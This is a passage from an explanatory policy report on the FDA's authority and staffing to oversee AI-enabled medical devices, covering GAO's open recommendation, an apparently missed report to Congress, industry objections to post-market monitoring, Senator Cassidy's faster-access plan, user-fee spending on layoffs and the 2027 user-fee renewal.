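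GAO still lists the recommendation as open and only partially addressed. The FDA told a House subcommittee on 22 May 2024 that it needed additional authority over AI devices. However, its legislative proposals for fiscal year 2027, which the health department released on 3 April 2026, contain nothing on the subject. In July 2026 the agency told GAO it was still evaluating which powers it might need.

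The FDA may not be solely responsible for the delay. In the same correspondence, it referred to the process by which the White House's Office of Management and Budget clears agencies' legislative proposals. The public record does not show whether the FDA has yet to settle on a list or has one that it cannot send.

### Whether the FDA needs new powers

In May 2024 the device industry group AdvaMed and the American Hospital Association told Representative Ami Bera, a member of the House's task force on AI, that the FDA's existing regulatory framework could accommodate AI devices (Eglovitch, 2024, *Groups tell Congress FDA does not need a new regulatory framework*).

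The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* accepts the existing routes to market but identifies "some gaps" in how devices are evaluated after deployment. It mentions bias, hallucinations and model drift.

AdvaMed (2025) sees no such gaps. It argues that the algorithms in authorized devices are locked, that changes to them are already subject to oversight, and that adverse event reports and recalls are a sufficient check. It says more reporting would raise costs without protecting patients any better.

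However, locking an algorithm does not prevent drift, and the maker decides first whether a change needs review. Adverse event reports also rarely reveal wrong predictions.

AdvaMed's argument about cost is stronger, because a company would have to collect the data and the FDA would have to pay people to read them. But according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, industry commenters told the FDA that manufacturers already collect and assess device logs and complaints. If so, sending the agency a regular summary should not cost them much.

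Some AI device makers are more open to changing the law. At a House hearing on AI in health care on 3 September 2025, Andrew Ibrahim of Viz.ai said he sympathized with the FDA because it was evaluating a technology it was "not really designed to evaluate right now". Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI* (2025) reported the remark.

*FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), a law review article, makes the more basic argument that AI does not fit the device framework at all, partly because the legal definition of a device has hardly changed since 1976. It also questions why the FDA treats AI products as substantially equivalent to technologies that predate AI. Better monitoring would not resolve this objection, because Congress would have to rewrite the test that devices must pass to reach the market. None of the requests that Congress and GAO made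 to the FDA went that far.

### The report due within 90 days

When Congress passed the FDA's funding for fiscal year 2026, it asked the agency to assess its existing powers and report within 90 days on any changes in the law it needed to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The instruction seems to come from a Senate committee report, not from the text of the law. The report accompanied the U.S. Senate's *S. 2256* (2025), an appropriations bill of 10 July 2025, seven months before the Reuters article. Newberger and colleagues explain that such instructions do not have the force of law, though Congress generally expects agencies to comply and can cut the budget of one that does not.

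Congress passed the funding in mid-November 2025, which made the report due in mid-February 2026, within days of the Reuters article. It is unclear whether the FDA delivered it. There is no public copy, but agencies can send such reports to committees without publishing them.

Other evidence suggests that the FDA missed the deadline. In its June 2026 briefing, four months after the report was due, the Congressional Research Service described the instruction but didn't mention any report from the FDA. Legis1, a site that summarizes such briefings, described the report as still to come, though it may have been relying on the briefing.

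GAO's July update is better evidence. A 2026 report listing the changes the FDA needed would have largely satisfied GAO's own recommendation, and GAO would probably have mentioned it, since it mentioned testimony from 2024 as partial progress. The FDA's statement that it was still evaluating its powers also suggests that it had not finished an assessment. However, the FDA may have delivered a report saying it needed no changes, which the wording of the instruction allows.

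A useful answer would address each power separately, including whether the FDA can make a company submit monitoring results for as long as its device is in use, require regular notice of software changes that the company decided not to file, and obtain the hospital records needed to check a prediction. The agency might be able to do some of this by writing new regulations under the present law, and Congress would need to know which of these powers require a new law. GAO's recall audit of December 2025 raised a similar question about recall plans, and the health department promised only to consider it.

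### Cassidy's plan for faster access

Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the HELP Committee, released *Patients and Families First* on 17 February 2026. According to the consultancy McDermott+ (2026), it reflects his priorities. Cassidy describes the document, which is not a bill, as the start of a bipartisan process.

Cassidy mainly complains that the FDA is slow and unpredictable. Companies told the committee about a "reviewer lottery", in which the answers to important questions depend on which few people handle an application. Cassidy also reports that the device center's leaders favor innovation, while its reviewers are more cautious.

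On software, Cassidy argues that the FDA reviews a device as a fixed product and allows few changes without another review. He warns that the backlog may overwhelm the agency as more companies submit updates. He recommends that Congress change or supplement the existing routes to market for software. He also wants the FDA to make full use of predetermined change control plans and to keep its oversight of clinical decision support within the limits Congress set in 2016.

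Cassidy does not say what a new route would look like, but he discusses one precedent, a pilot the FDA began in 2017. The agency examined how companies developed, tested and updated software, then gave those it approved more freedom to launch products without a full review of each one. The pilot ended in 2022 with mixed results. The FDA partly blamed its lack of legal authority, since companies had little reason to join a program that might not last.

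A permanent version would rely on trust in the company, as Harrison.ai's petition did, and would face some of the same objections. One possible advantage over the petition is that the FDA would inspect the company's methods directly rather than infer its competence from an earlier clearance.

None of the report's 15 recommendations concerns monitoring AI devices after sale. Cassidy does say that AI could improve surveillance of medical products, and that the FDA should be able to move an AI tool to a higher or lower risk class as experience with it accumulates. But he does not propose a way to collect data on how the tool performs in use, and the FDA could hardly justify changing its class without them.

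Faster access and closer monitoring are compatible in principle, and the FDA's discussion paper combines them. But Cassidy's recommendations would speed up access without adding the monitoring. Delay can harm patients whose cancer a program would have found. However, a quicker route for software would weaken the stage at which the FDA catches the most problems in applications, and adverse event reports are a poor substitute.

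The two aims also depend on the same people. Cassidy writes that the FDA will need a sufficient team of AI experts and recommends external fellowships to attract them. His discussion of AI expertise does not mention the specialists who left in 2025. If inexperienced reviewers are partly why decisions are inconsistent, as some companies' lawyers have suggested, replacing those specialists would help companies as well as patients.

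### Severance pay and user fees

On 14 July 2026 Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked GAO to examine whether the FDA had used fees from drug and device companies to pay for the 2025 layoffs, and whether this was legal. The law limits the fees to specified activities, mainly product review.

The FDA has acknowledged part of this. At a meeting with drug companies on 19 February 2026, it said that it had used drug fees to pay the unused leave and severance owed to dismissed employees who had worked on fee-funded reviews. It expected the payments to raise payroll costs in fiscal year 2026 too. Pallone's letter contains no comparable statement about device fees, so it is unclear whether the FDA used those for severance too.

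Payroll charged to the drug program rose nearly 6%, from $918 million in fiscal year 2024 to $972 million in 2025, while the FDA was losing staff. Severance may not explain all of the increase, because ordinary pay rises would account for some of it and most of the departing employees worked for part of the year. The FDA told the companies that its staff count for the program was high because it included people on administrative leave, so an official count can overstate how many people are available to do reviews.

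House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Requests GAO Review FDA's Use of User Fee Funds on DOGE* (2026) states that the permitted uses of user fees do not include the costs of the layoffs. The FDA could reply that severance is part of the cost of employing people to do fee-funded work. Pallone has asked GAO to assess the FDA's legal justification.

His letter does not mention AI, but the answers could help judge the FDA's capacity to review AI devices. He asked which center and office the departed employees came from. The answer might confirm or correct the insiders' figures for the AI units. He also asked how many of the remaining staff could not work on certain reviews because they were discussing jobs with outside employers. That number could matter for AI specialists, whose skills are in demand at the companies they regulate.

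The FDA had not answered the same questions from the committee's Democratic staff. GAO may also be slow to answer, since its recall study came out nearly two years after senators requested it. At that pace, its findings would arrive in mid-2028, after the deadline for renewing the user fees.

### Pending legislation and the 2027 renewal

Congress had passed no comprehensive update of medical device law for AI by June 2026, according to Legis1. The following proposals could still affect the FDA's capacity to oversee AI devices.

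| Proposal | Staff | Money | Powers over AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| House appropriations bill for fiscal year 2027 (H.R. 8646) | The committee questions whether staffing is adequate | Cuts to the FDA, according to dissenting members | No new monitoring power in the published legal summaries |
| Renewal of the user-fee programs, due by 30 September 2027 | Could set new hiring goals | Would continue the fees for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 | Depends on what Congress adds |
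| Cassidy's new route for software | Could reduce the number of full reviews | Not specified | Would change how software reaches the market |

The House passed H.R. 8646 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate received it four days later, according to Daily Intake. In the accompanying report, the House committee encouraged the FDA to use AI itself "to the fullest extent appropriate" to speed up reviews. It also urged the agency to form a team of experts in AI-enabled drug development. Newberger and colleagues saw no clear reason to limit such a team to drugs. They also noted that the FDA's chief AI officer had left with Makary and that, as far as they knew, nobody had filled the post.

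AI tools could save reviewers time on summaries and searches, which might partly make up for the smaller staff. They are less likely to replace a specialist who knows how to look for weaknesses in a company's model, and someone would have to check the tools' work for mistakes.

*Riders on the Storm Part 3* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) discusses selected device provisions, including ones on the cybersecurity of Chinese diabetes equipment and the repair of used devices, but none on monitoring AI devices. The committee also told the FDA to suspend a rule on laboratory tests that a court had struck down more than a year earlier, which suggests that the committee does not always follow device regulation closely.

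The user-fee renewal gives Congress its best opportunity to attach other changes, because the FDA cannot easily do without the fees and Congress therefore has a strong reason to pass the renewal on time. Fees would have supplied $3.4 billion of the FDA's $7 billion budget under the Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2026, according to Food Safety News' *Senate committee seeks to rein in some of President Trump's USDA, FDA* (2025). Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told Roll Call that everyone expects such a "reckoning" at least once every five years.

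The FDA negotiates the fees and goals with the industry before Congress votes. Companies mostly want quick and predictable reviews, and are unlikely to offer to pay for monitoring that AdvaMed considers worthless. If Congress wants the fees to support monitoring of AI devices, it will probably have to require it.

It could also improve the hiring goals, which do not count departures. The current agreement set minimum goals totaling 210 hires in the device center's program for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. In 2025 the FDA came close to its target for new hires even as the device center lost about a fifth of its staff. The FDA already publishes net hiring figures for its two drug centers. Similar figures for each device office, with AI specialists listed separately, would show whether the agency was rebuilding the expertise it lost.

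Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026 and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce any bills that have not become law by then. As the majority party, Democrats will take the chairmanship of the HELP Committee from Republicans. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI, and Democrats on Pallone's committee could use the same powers to seek the staffing and spending records that the FDA did not provide. Giving the FDA new powers would still require President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Without new legislation, the committees can still ask the FDA for the report on AI monitoring that was due in February 2026.
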